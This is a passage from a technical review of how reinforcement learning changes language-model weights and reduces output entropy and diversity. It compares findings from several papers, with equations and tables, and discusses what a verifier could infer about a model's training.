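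where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two common measures of the shift in singular values are

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\lVert \sigma(W_1)-\sigma(W_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma(W_0)\rVert_2}, \qquad \delta_{\max} = \max_i \frac{|\sigma_i(W_1)-\sigma_i(W_0)|}{\sigma_1(W_0)}$$

NSS measures the change across all the singular values $\sigma(W)$ of a weight matrix $W$, while $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in any one singular value, divided by the largest singular value.

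Rotation needs the $k$ strongest output directions of each matrix, set side by side as the columns of $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{1,k}$. The principal angles between the two sets are

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^{\top}U_{1,k}\big)$$

If all the angles are zero, the leading directions span the same space as before training. An angle of 90 degrees means training has completely replaced one of those directions. The same formula works for the input directions.

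The last measure compares the changes made by two runs, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$:

$$\cos(\Delta_A,\Delta_B) = \frac{\sum_{ij}\Delta_{A,ij}\,\Delta_{B,ij}}{\lVert\Delta_A\rVert_F\,\lVert\Delta_B\rVert_F}$$

The cosine between two weight changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random changes to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, its magnitude is typically about 0.0002, so even a cosine of 0.02 is far larger than expected by chance.

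### RL changes the same places in run after run

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five published models that different teams trained with verifiable-reward RL from the same parent, a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training data covered mathematics, code and mixed tasks. For each pair of models, the paper divides the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the network's 13th block, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

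The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows or columns. In a run the researchers trained themselves, the stripes were visible after 240 steps and stayed in place to step 1,200 as more weights changed.

Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. One is a limit on each step. RL adjusts the model on its own answers, so the output probabilities can't move far at once, even without an explicit penalty, because clipping limits the ratio of new to old probabilities. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the KL divergence between the new and old model is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, records how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction. If the divergence is at most $K$ and every direction used has a sensitivity of at least $\mu$, then

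$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

up to a small correction.

The next gate is the geometry of the pretrained matrix. A change $\Delta W$ can shift no singular value by more than $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$, its own largest singular value. It can turn the leading $k$ singular directions by an angle whose sine is at most $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2/\gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$-th singular value and the next. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL therefore changes the weights along directions to which the outputs are less sensitive, and not along the leading ones. The last gate is rounding to BF16, which hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern of changes look sparse.

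The inequalities prove less than the rest of the paper's title, "RLVR Provably Learns Off the Principals", suggests. They hold for any small weight change, including one made by SFT, and they limit how much the principal directions can turn without showing that RL avoids them. They also apply to only a single training step, and R1-Zero took 10,400. In directions of low sensitivity $\mu$ is small, so the limit on weight changes is loosest where the theory predicts the changes will occur.

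To test the role of rounding, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more weight changes would be large enough to reach the next stored value. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky also raised the learning rate, but saw only a small drop in sparsity between checkpoints at most 32 steps apart. Both results could be right if the changes build up over a whole run, but the size of the effect is unknown because Zhu and colleagues give no figures.

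Another experiment rotated some attention matrices of a 4-billion-weight model without changing its outputs, and in one layer also reordered the attention heads. After RL, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the changes. But rounding alone would produce the same result, because rotation moves the small weights to new positions, and small weights are the ones whose stored values change most easily. Rounding could also explain their finding that RL tends to miss "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, because those are often large weights.

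They also froze part of the model and trained the rest. After 500 steps, the fully trained model averaged 58.6 per cent on four mathematics tests. Training only the principal half of the weights gave 55.4 per cent, and training only the other half gave 56.9. Training only the weights that were small or non-principal, 74 per cent of the total, gave 58.4, while training a random selection of the same size gave 56.9. These differences favour their account, but they are only one to three points, and rounding may also contribute to them.

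### Does SFT distort the spectrum?

The most useful claim for a verifier is that RL preserves a model's singular values and SFT distorts them. Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RL checkpoints from an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 pipeline, from the 1.5-billion-weight family, and from a 14-billion-weight base model to which another team had applied SFT and RL separately. In all three, RL left the singular values almost identical and rotated the leading directions only slightly, while SFT changed both more. Models trained with DPO, with its relative SimPO, or with RL on agent tasks also showed the RL pattern, so even if the test is reliable, it can't distinguish verifiable-reward RL from preference training.

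Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that post-training of all kinds almost preserves the spectrum (the list of singular values). They compared public checkpoints before and after 29 training stages, 11 of which used SFT and 18 of which used RL, DPO or related methods. The stages came from 12 chains, each made up of a starting model and the models trained from it, and the models had 1.5 to 14 billion weights. At every stage, the cosine similarity between the parent's singular values and the trained model's exceeded 0.9999.

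Their own figures show a sizeable difference, though:

| Training step | Number | Relative size of change | Largest singular-value shift (mean over matrices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT from the base model | 11 | 0.6 to 29% | 0.04 to 8.6% |
| RL, DPO or similar after SFT | 12 | 0.03 to 0.7% | 0.01 to 0.03% |
| RL or similar directly from the base model, four 7B models | 4 | 0.1 to 0.5% | 0.01 to 0.02% |
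| RL directly from the listed parent, two Qwen3 models | 2 | 8.1 and 8.3% | 1.3% |

Most of the conflict between the two papers comes from the metric. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, and training raises the 1 to 1.1, an increase of 10 per cent. The cosine similarity between the lists before and after training is still 0.99995, because the 10 dominates both. Scaling the whole matrix uniformly would leave the cosine at exactly 1. Both papers analysed Klear-Reasoner, an 8-billion-weight model. Its SFT stage shifted the most affected singular value by an average of 8.6 per cent of the largest one, compared with 0.02 per cent for its RL stage. Zhu and colleagues treat the SFT shift as a distortion, yet the cosine for that stage is 0.99993.

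Model size can't explain the disagreement, since the two studies cover the same range and share several checkpoints. Learning rate and training length probably account for much of the remaining gap between SFT and RL. In the GRRR figures, the shift in singular values broadly rises with the size of the weight change, which varies almost fiftyfold across the SFT runs. The lightest SFT run changed the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 0.6 per cent and shifted its singular values by 0.04 per cent. For Zephyr, a DPO model, the figures were 0.7 and 0.03 per cent, so a verifier could not tell the two apart by either measure. Neither study varied the SFT learning rate while holding the data fixed, which would show how much of the effect is due to the method.

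Longer RL also changes the weights more. DeepScaleR and ProRL, two models in the 1.5-billion-weight family, started RL from the same checkpoint. DeepScaleR's weights changed by 0.1 per cent, while ProRL's changed by 0.5 per cent over more than 3,000 steps.

*GRRR* also divides each weight change into parts by writing it in the parent's directions, $P = U_0^{\top}\Delta W V_0$. The diagonal entries of $P$ change the strengths of existing routes, and the other entries mix one route's input with another's output. Any part of the change that $P$ cannot express lies outside the parent's routes. Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part from trained models and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had raised the average score by at least one point, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score before the removal.

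The exception was the 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 49.2 to 28.9 per cent. Its answers got stuck in loops of repeated reconsideration, with "Wait" appearing an average of 172 times per answer instead of 46.

That model's SFT stage put 20 per cent of the squared size of its change on the diagonal, and Klear-Reasoner's put 15 per cent. A random change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would put about 0.02 per cent there. The other nine SFT stages put at most 1.1 per cent there, as did nearly all the RL runs. A large diagonal share therefore points to heavy SFT, but a small one doesn't point to RL. The split between the other two parts doesn't help tell SFT from RL, because it depends mainly on the shapes of the matrices.

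### Equal rotation in a small experiment

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) report in an unfinished draft, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, that SFT and RL rotate the singular vectors by almost the same amount. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B with SFT, then with PPO from the SFT checkpoint, on a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. The singular values hardly changed at either stage. In the matrix they plot, the rotation angles for SFT and RL overlap. They are 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors and approach 90 degrees for the weakest.

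There are several reasons not to rely on this similarity. The draft's SFT run used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is typical for RL, so the similarity fits the view that SFT resembles RL when its steps are small. The draft also kept all the singular vectors, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept only the leading ones. The weak directions often have nearly equal singular values, so the gap $\gamma_k$ is tiny and almost any small change can rotate them a lot. The draft has no control, such as a random change of the same size. Since RL began from the SFT checkpoint, the RL model contains the whole SFT change, so angles measured from the original base would be nearly equal anyway.

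Directions can differ even when the angles are equal. When Jin and colleagues replaced the directions in the RL-trained Llama with those of its SFT checkpoint, the model's accuracy on a changed version of the game fell from 16.2 to 10.6 per cent. The same replacement in Qwen lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

### A comparison that may use the wrong parent

The fairest comparison in either large study is the 14-billion-weight pair, because the SFT and RL models started from the same base and reached similar math scores. Zhu and colleagues report that SFT distorts this model and RL does not. But Qi and colleagues find that the two weight changes are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 and almost the same size. They conclude that when data and compute match, the algorithm has almost no effect on the direction of the update.

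The two papers name different parent models. Zhu and colleagues subtract Qwen3-14B-Base, the pretrained model, while *GRRR* lists Qwen3-14B, which its developer had already post-trained. If the pretrained model is the true parent, both of the *GRRR* differences contain the developer's entire post-training in reverse, a large shared change that would obscure the effects of SFT and RL.

The published figures fit this explanation. Suppose the shared part is 8.25 per cent of the size of the weights, RL adds almost nothing, and SFT adds a change at right angles that brings its total to 8.4 per cent. The cosine would then be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98, as reported. The weight counts also support the explanation. Zhu and colleagues found 68 per cent of weights unchanged after RL and 19 per cent after SFT, which is hardly possible if the two changes are nearly the same. The other Qwen3 model in the last row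 of the table has the same unusually large change, and *GRRR* also lists a different parent for it than Zhu and colleagues do.

This is an inference from the papers' tables, and recomputing the weight differences from both possible parent models would settle it. If it is right, the strongest evidence that the algorithm doesn't matter disappears, along with the only two examples of RL moving the weights by more than 1 per cent.

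### Do two RL runs move in the same direction?

Two RL runs that change the same weights haven't necessarily learned the same thing, because they can change those weights in different directions. For example, if one run raises two weights by the same amount and another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, the cosine similarity between their changes is zero.

Qi and colleagues compared models that separate teams had trained from the same starting point, using cosines over the off-diagonal part of $P$. The cosines ranged from 0.003 to 0.037 for pairs of RL runs, and from 0.009 to 0.146 for pairs of one SFT and one RL run, excluding the doubtful Qwen3 pair. The runs are nearly orthogonal, but every cosine was above chance, so the parent or the subject matter gives them a slight common tendency.

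SFT runs may be more alike, but this is less certain. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across tasks in which SFT updates had large cosines and RL updates were nearly orthogonal (at right angles). The only SFT pair in *GRRR* had a cosine of 0.022, well within the RL range. The difference could come from the data, since SFT runs that share a teacher or an answer format would be pulled the same way whatever the task. A verifier with a single new model has no pair to compare, so this measure would at best help when a developer releases several models from one parent.

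When RL follows SFT, the weight change it makes is also nearly orthogonal to the SFT change, with cosines below 0.008 in absolute value. Across 12 such sequences, six cosines were significantly negative, three were weakly positive and three matched chance. The negative cosines suggest that RL sometimes undoes a little of what SFT did.

### From SFT to RL one ingredient at a time

Published checkpoints differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what causes any contrast between SFT and RL. Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the parent matrix and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the entire change:

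$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits the weight change to at most $r$ independent directions, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. With $r = 16$, changing a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16.8 million weights requires training only 131,072 numbers.

They measured how evenly the change spreads over its routes with the effective rank:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

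Here the $\sigma_i$ are computed from the change, not the full matrix. A change with 16 equally strong routes gives 16, and a change with only one active route gives 1. Rotation was measured by how much of the space spanned by the routes at one training step remained at a later one.

The experiment used eight Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion weights, two sets of mathematics problems, and learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-3}$. It had four settings:

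| Setting | Training text | Weight on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | reference answers | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | model's own answers, sampled in advance | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| The same with a baseline | the same answers | reward minus the group's mean reward |
| GRPO | model's own answers, sampled during training | reward minus the group's mean, with clipping |

Under GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it fell at low and high rates but rose at intermediate ones after about 25 steps. At low learning rates, the training trajectories changed direction much faster under GRPO than under SFT, and this gap narrowed as the rate increased. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning behaved like SFT, and adding the baseline made it behave like GRPO. Switching to the model's own answers or to live sampling made little difference.

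The baseline cancels any push that all the answers to one question share, such as a push towards a common format. If 4 of 16 answers are right, then without a baseline each right answer has a weight of 1 in the update and each wrong answer has a weight of 0. With the baseline, these weights become 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to zero over the group, so only the difference between right and wrong answers affects the update.

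Liu and colleagues analysed this in a simplified model trained on pairs of related inputs. The baseline retains a fraction $(1-\rho_a^2)/2$ of the shared part of the error and $(1-\rho_a\rho_o)/2$ of the contrasting part, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_o$ are the correlations within a pair along familiar and newly useful directions. With $\rho_a = 0.8$ and $\rho_o = -0.5$, it retains 18 per cent of the shared part and 70 per cent of the contrasting part. With most of the shared part removed, successive updates point in more varied directions, so the routes turn faster.

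Liu and colleagues found fast rotation in the directions of the small weight change, while Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotates the leading directions of the full weight matrix. Both can be true because a small change can hardly turn the full matrix's leading directions.

The result shows that more than one property separates SFT from RL. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the source of the text largely determined how many weights changed, whereas here it had little effect on the shape of the change. A verifier would still struggle to use the difference, because effective rank also falls under SFT at a low learning rate and the released model shows only the end of training. RL with preference rewards and RL with checkable rewards also share the baseline, so it does not indicate which kind of reward was used.

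### When the developer names no parent

Every measure in this section starts by subtracting the parent model's weights, and the doubtful Qwen3 figures show what can happen when the wrong parent is used. If the developer doesn't name the parent, a verifier needs a lineage test, which identifies the model another was trained from. A simple test that compares weights would probably often find the original base model, because the largest post-training change in *GRRR* is 29 per cent, whereas two unrelated matrices of the same shape and similar overall size differ by about $\sqrt{2}$ times that size, or 141 per cent. None of these studies ran such a test, so its accuracy is unknown.

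Identifying the exact parent checkpoint is harder. DeepScaleR and ProRL differ from their shared parent by 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. If their changes are at right angles, the two models differ from each other by 0.51 per cent, so ProRL is almost as close to DeepScaleR as to its true parent. Angles distinguish the true parent from DeepScaleR better than distances do. Measured from the true parent, the two changes have a cosine near zero. Measured from DeepScaleR, the changes leading to ProRL and to the parent have a cosine of about 0.2, which shows that DeepScaleR is not the common starting point.

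A developer could also disguise the lineage with the rotation that Zhu and colleagues used in their experiment, which scrambles individual weights without affecting the outputs. Rotation preserves singular values, so a verifier could still match the spectra of the altered matrices. The verifier could then look for the rotation that best lines up the two models and undo it, as a toy program from Jin and colleagues does for a pair of small matrices. The RL change itself might still be lost, because rounding a rotated matrix to BF16 again adds an error of about 0.15 per cent of the matrix's size, which is larger than the entire change from DeepScaleR's RL.

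The most serious gap arises when the developer never releases the checkpoint between SFT and RL. Klear-Reasoner's SFT stage changed the weights by 29 per cent, and its RL stage changed them by 0.2 per cent in a direction nearly at right angles to the SFT change. RL therefore accounts for about 0.005 per cent of the squared size of the total change from the base model, and nothing in the weights identifies that part.

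If several RL models were released from the same hidden checkpoint, the verifier could average their weights to approximate that parent. For example, if four models' changes were equal in size and at right angles to one another, the average would be half as far from the parent as any one of the models.

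## Falling entropy and diversity in outputs

RL tends to make a model's outputs less varied. A verifier can look for this without the parent checkpoint, which every comparison of weights requires.

### Why reward narrows a distribution

Suppose a model could give any probability to any answer. The RL objective, reward minus a KL penalty, then has an exact optimum. At that point, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which is true only if $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ has the same value for every answer. Solving for the probability gives

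$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The new probability is the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, divided by a sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The second and third are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0.

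| Penalty strength $\beta$ | 1st (wrong) | 2nd (right) | 3rd (right) | 4th (wrong) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before RL | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 1.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.397 | 0.001 | 1.03 |
| close to 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.97 |

As the penalty weakens, only the two correct answers remain, and entropy falls from 1.85 to 0.97 bits. Their ratio stays at 3 to 2 throughout because both earn the same reward. At R1-Zero's penalty strength of 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty barely limited the narrowing.

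A preference reward narrows the output distribution further, because a reward model rarely gives two answers the same score. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a weak penalty amplifies even small gaps in reward. If a reward model scored the second answer 1.0 and the third 0.9, then at $\beta = 0.02$ the odds between them would rise from 3:2 to about 223:1.

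With no penalty, the objective doesn't determine the split between the correct answers. A model that always gives the second answer earns as much as one that varies, so the path of training decides the outcome. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out that path for a simplified model with a separate logit for each answer. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. One step of policy-gradient RL, the family to which GRPO belongs, changes the logit of answer $a$ by

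$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(a)$ the advantage. In the example, half the probability is on correct answers, so both of them have an advantage of 0.5. But the second answer's logit rises by $0.15\eta$ and the third's by only $0.10\eta$, because the model produces the second more often. If training follows this rule in very small steps, the second answer is three times as likely as the third by the time accuracy reaches 92 per cent, and six times as likely at 98 per cent. Entropy is then 0.76 bits, below the 0.97 that the formula with a vanishing penalty gives. Real models share weights between answers, so the numbers only illustrate the tendency.

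Cui and colleagues also derived the change in entropy from one step. It is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the answers that the model already favours also tend to have the higher advantages. RL therefore lowers entropy when it confirms what the model already does, and can raise it when the right answer is rare. If only the fourth answer were correct, lifting it from 0.10 to 0.25 and shrinking the others in proportion would raise entropy from 1.85 to 1.96 bits, and entropy would start to fall only later. In on-policy GRPO training of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the measured covariance stayed positive throughout and followed the measured fall in entropy closely.

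### Entropy during verifiable-reward RL

Cui and colleagues ran RL with verifiable rewards on 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using mathematics and programming problems. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, entropy fell steeply and then levelled off near zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, those figures had reached 94 and 93 per cent. Measuring entropy on training problems would therefore hardly help to tell a run of 800 steps from one of 2,400.

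They also found that a simple curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and accuracy on held-out problems, $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Entropy $H$ is measured here with natural logarithms, so $e^H$ is an effective number of choices per token. It is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when the model splits probability evenly between two tokens. Accuracy rises linearly as this number falls, reaching a maximum of $b-a$ at zero entropy. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. The fitted $a$ and $b$ were the same for three RL algorithms but changed with model size and training data.

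The fit doesn't help a verifier much because it relates entropy to accuracy without including the number of steps, and a verifier without the training log can't find $a$ and $b$. Cui and colleagues also limit the law to runs in which the developer doesn't intervene on entropy, and mention that entropy behaved differently in other work that used different models or off-policy data.

In a smaller example, Verma trained an agent to search for information. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

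Outputs can keep getting less diverse after accuracy has stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes over its training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They measured Pass@1, the chance that one attempt is right, and Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, Pass@1 on two hard mathematics tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

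If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its Pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem solved once in eight attempts already has a Pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on it can't improve that score, but still concentrates probability on the favoured solutions. Problems solved in seven or eight of eight rollouts made up 16.0 per cent of the training weight at the start and 64.3 per cent at the end. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The loss of variety therefore depends on which problems the developer keeps training on and for how long.

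Pass@256 might help estimate the length of a run, since it kept changing after accuracy plateaued. But it requires hundreds of samples per problem and a parent checkpoint for comparison.

### Whether entropy has to fall

Later experiments show that a model can learn from RL without a lasting drop in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen mathematics model with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. In one run they added an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards spread-out predictions. They applied it only when entropy fell below its starting level, and adjusted its strength during training. Entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and hovered around that level. Accuracy on a hard competition test still rose, and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed.

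Their results also weaken the case for a general law linking entropy to accuracy. Across their checkpoints, the rank correlation between the two was −0.89 on a coding test, 0.05 on one year's competition problems and 0.63 on a test of instruction following.

Training settings that developers choose for other reasons also affect entropy. GRPO's clipping limits how far one batch can change a token's probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens that training would otherwise make more likely. When Jin, Gao and colleagues raised it to 1.28, entropy stopped collapsing and even rose. When they instead loosened the lower limit to 0.72, entropy collapsed more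 severely than with the standard settings, because rare tokens with negative advantages could lose more probability. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found, through theory and experiment, that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper one reduces it.

Using each batch for more updates made entropy fall faster under standard clipping and rise faster with the higher limit. Training on less varied problems also lowered entropy, but a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on all 17,000. Low entropy could therefore result from a small dataset as easily as from a large amount of RL.

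*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights, using competition mathematics and tasks where the model operates software. GRPO removed nearly 90 per cent of the entropy. RLOO, a simpler method that uses each batch once and doesn't clip, removed considerably less. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, preserved even more, and in some runs entropy rose out of control.

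Rounding affects entropy as well as the weights. Common training software rounds the logarithms of the old and new probabilities to BF16 before computing the ratio between them. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the ratio slightly too large on average, so it reaches its upper limit early for rewarded tokens and its lower limit late for penalized ones. The proven bias is only about 0.01 per cent for a token with a probability of 0.01, so the theorem alone can't explain much. Their experiment is more persuasive. After they removed this rounding and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, a DAPO run that had lost entropy gained it instead. They changed both at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Still, they conclude that some reported collapses may be artefacts of numerical precision.

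### Preference training and answers that look alike

Researchers noticed the loss of variety in RLHF models before verifiable-reward RL became common. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low-entropy outputs among the known characteristics of such models. An early study by Kirk and colleagues compared the same models after SFT and after RLHF. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the study found that RLHF reduces diversity both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

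Karouzos and colleagues then asked which stage is responsible. They used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models, whose developer publishes the training data and the model after each stage. They drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries and stories. They removed any reasoning trace, converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs. The Think models learned to reason from the traces of two other models. The Instruct models started from the Think models' SFT checkpoint and learned from more varied sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with verifiable-reward RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

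| Models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks. SFT caused most of the loss in both families that had it, and RL alone caused very little. If a verifier found that a model had lost 60 per cent of its base model's diversity, that would be evidence of post-training, but the best guess from these figures would be SFT on outputs from a narrow set of teachers.

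Differences in measurement may explain why the RL-Zero figure seems to conflict with a 90 per cent fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues measured uncertainty over single tokens on problems from the training set, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of finished answers across many subjects. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. The Olmo results are consistent with this. The RL-Zero models kept almost all their variety in story writing, which earned no reward, while on school mathematics problems RL cut the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. Sampling temperature may also hide some of the effect. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the developer recommends 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature makes the base model's answers less varied.

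In a more controlled test, Dierking and colleagues trained models from the GPT, Llama and Gemma families on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the training always favoured the same side. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made the models choose that side by default, on both new and familiar topics and in both free text and multiple choice. Under SFT, the models chose it on nearly all held-out questions after seeing a small fraction of the data. The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. One-sided answers are therefore evidence of one-sided training data, and any of the three methods can produce them.

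Claims about sameness across models are more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In its best-known example, it reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that visual inspection, clustering and labels of what each answer compared time to all contradicted the two-cluster description. They also object that the original paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, because answers to the same question naturally resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

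### Random numbers and coin tosses

Asking a model for a random choice gives a cleaner test, because the right distribution is known. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's instruction-tuned versions and with Tülu models after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. When asked for sequences of random integers, the aligned models were about ten times further from a true random sample than the base models, or more. True random sequences most often contained three repeats, as did the base model's. The aligned models' sequences most often contained none, as people's tend to when they try to look random. Among the 70-billion-weight models, the SFT version came closer to randomness than the versions with further training.

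That ordering is the most useful part for a verifier because the models share a parent, so the gap between the SFT version and the others must come from the training after SFT. In the Tülu recipe, that training was DPO followed by a small amount of verifiable-reward RL, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how extreme the effect can be. Its experiment asked one model for random values 200 times in each of several formats:

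| Request | Favourite answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| Coin toss | heads | 85% |

The coin toss has 0.61 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls, so the concentration isn't tied to one memorized word. Five other model families were also predictable, but they didn't all favour the same number between 1 and 100. Their favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

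Output diversity also depends on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 picked integers from −10 to 10 almost uniformly when the instructions were in English and always gave the same integer when they were in Chinese. A verifier who tested only in English could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same weights from one who tested only in Chinese.

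### A test from text alone

A verifier who sees only text can repeat a single open-ended prompt, in a new conversation each time, and sort the answers into clusters that mean the same thing. If $n_c$ of $N$ answers fall into cluster $c$, the estimated entropy is

$$\hat H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\log_2\frac{n_c}{N}$$

The verifier then runs the same prompt on a reference model and compares the two figures. Repeating this over many prompts reduces the influence of any prompt that has an obvious answer.

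Small samples make varied models look narrower than they are. Sixteen answers can never give more than 4 bits, because at most they fall into 16 separate clusters. Suppose model A chooses evenly among 100 answers and model B among 16:

| | Model A (bits) | Model B (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Expected estimate from 200 samples | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Expected estimate from 16 samples | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

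With 16 samples, more than three quarters of the difference disappears. A standard correction adds $(K-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, where $K$ is the number of clusters observed and $N$ is the number of samples. For model A it raises the estimate from 3.9 to only about 4.5 bits, because $K$ excludes answers that never appeared. Small samples distort the comparison less when the models' outputs already vary little. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the equivalent of 3.4 distinct answers for the base model and 1.8 for the finished ones, well below the ceiling of 16.

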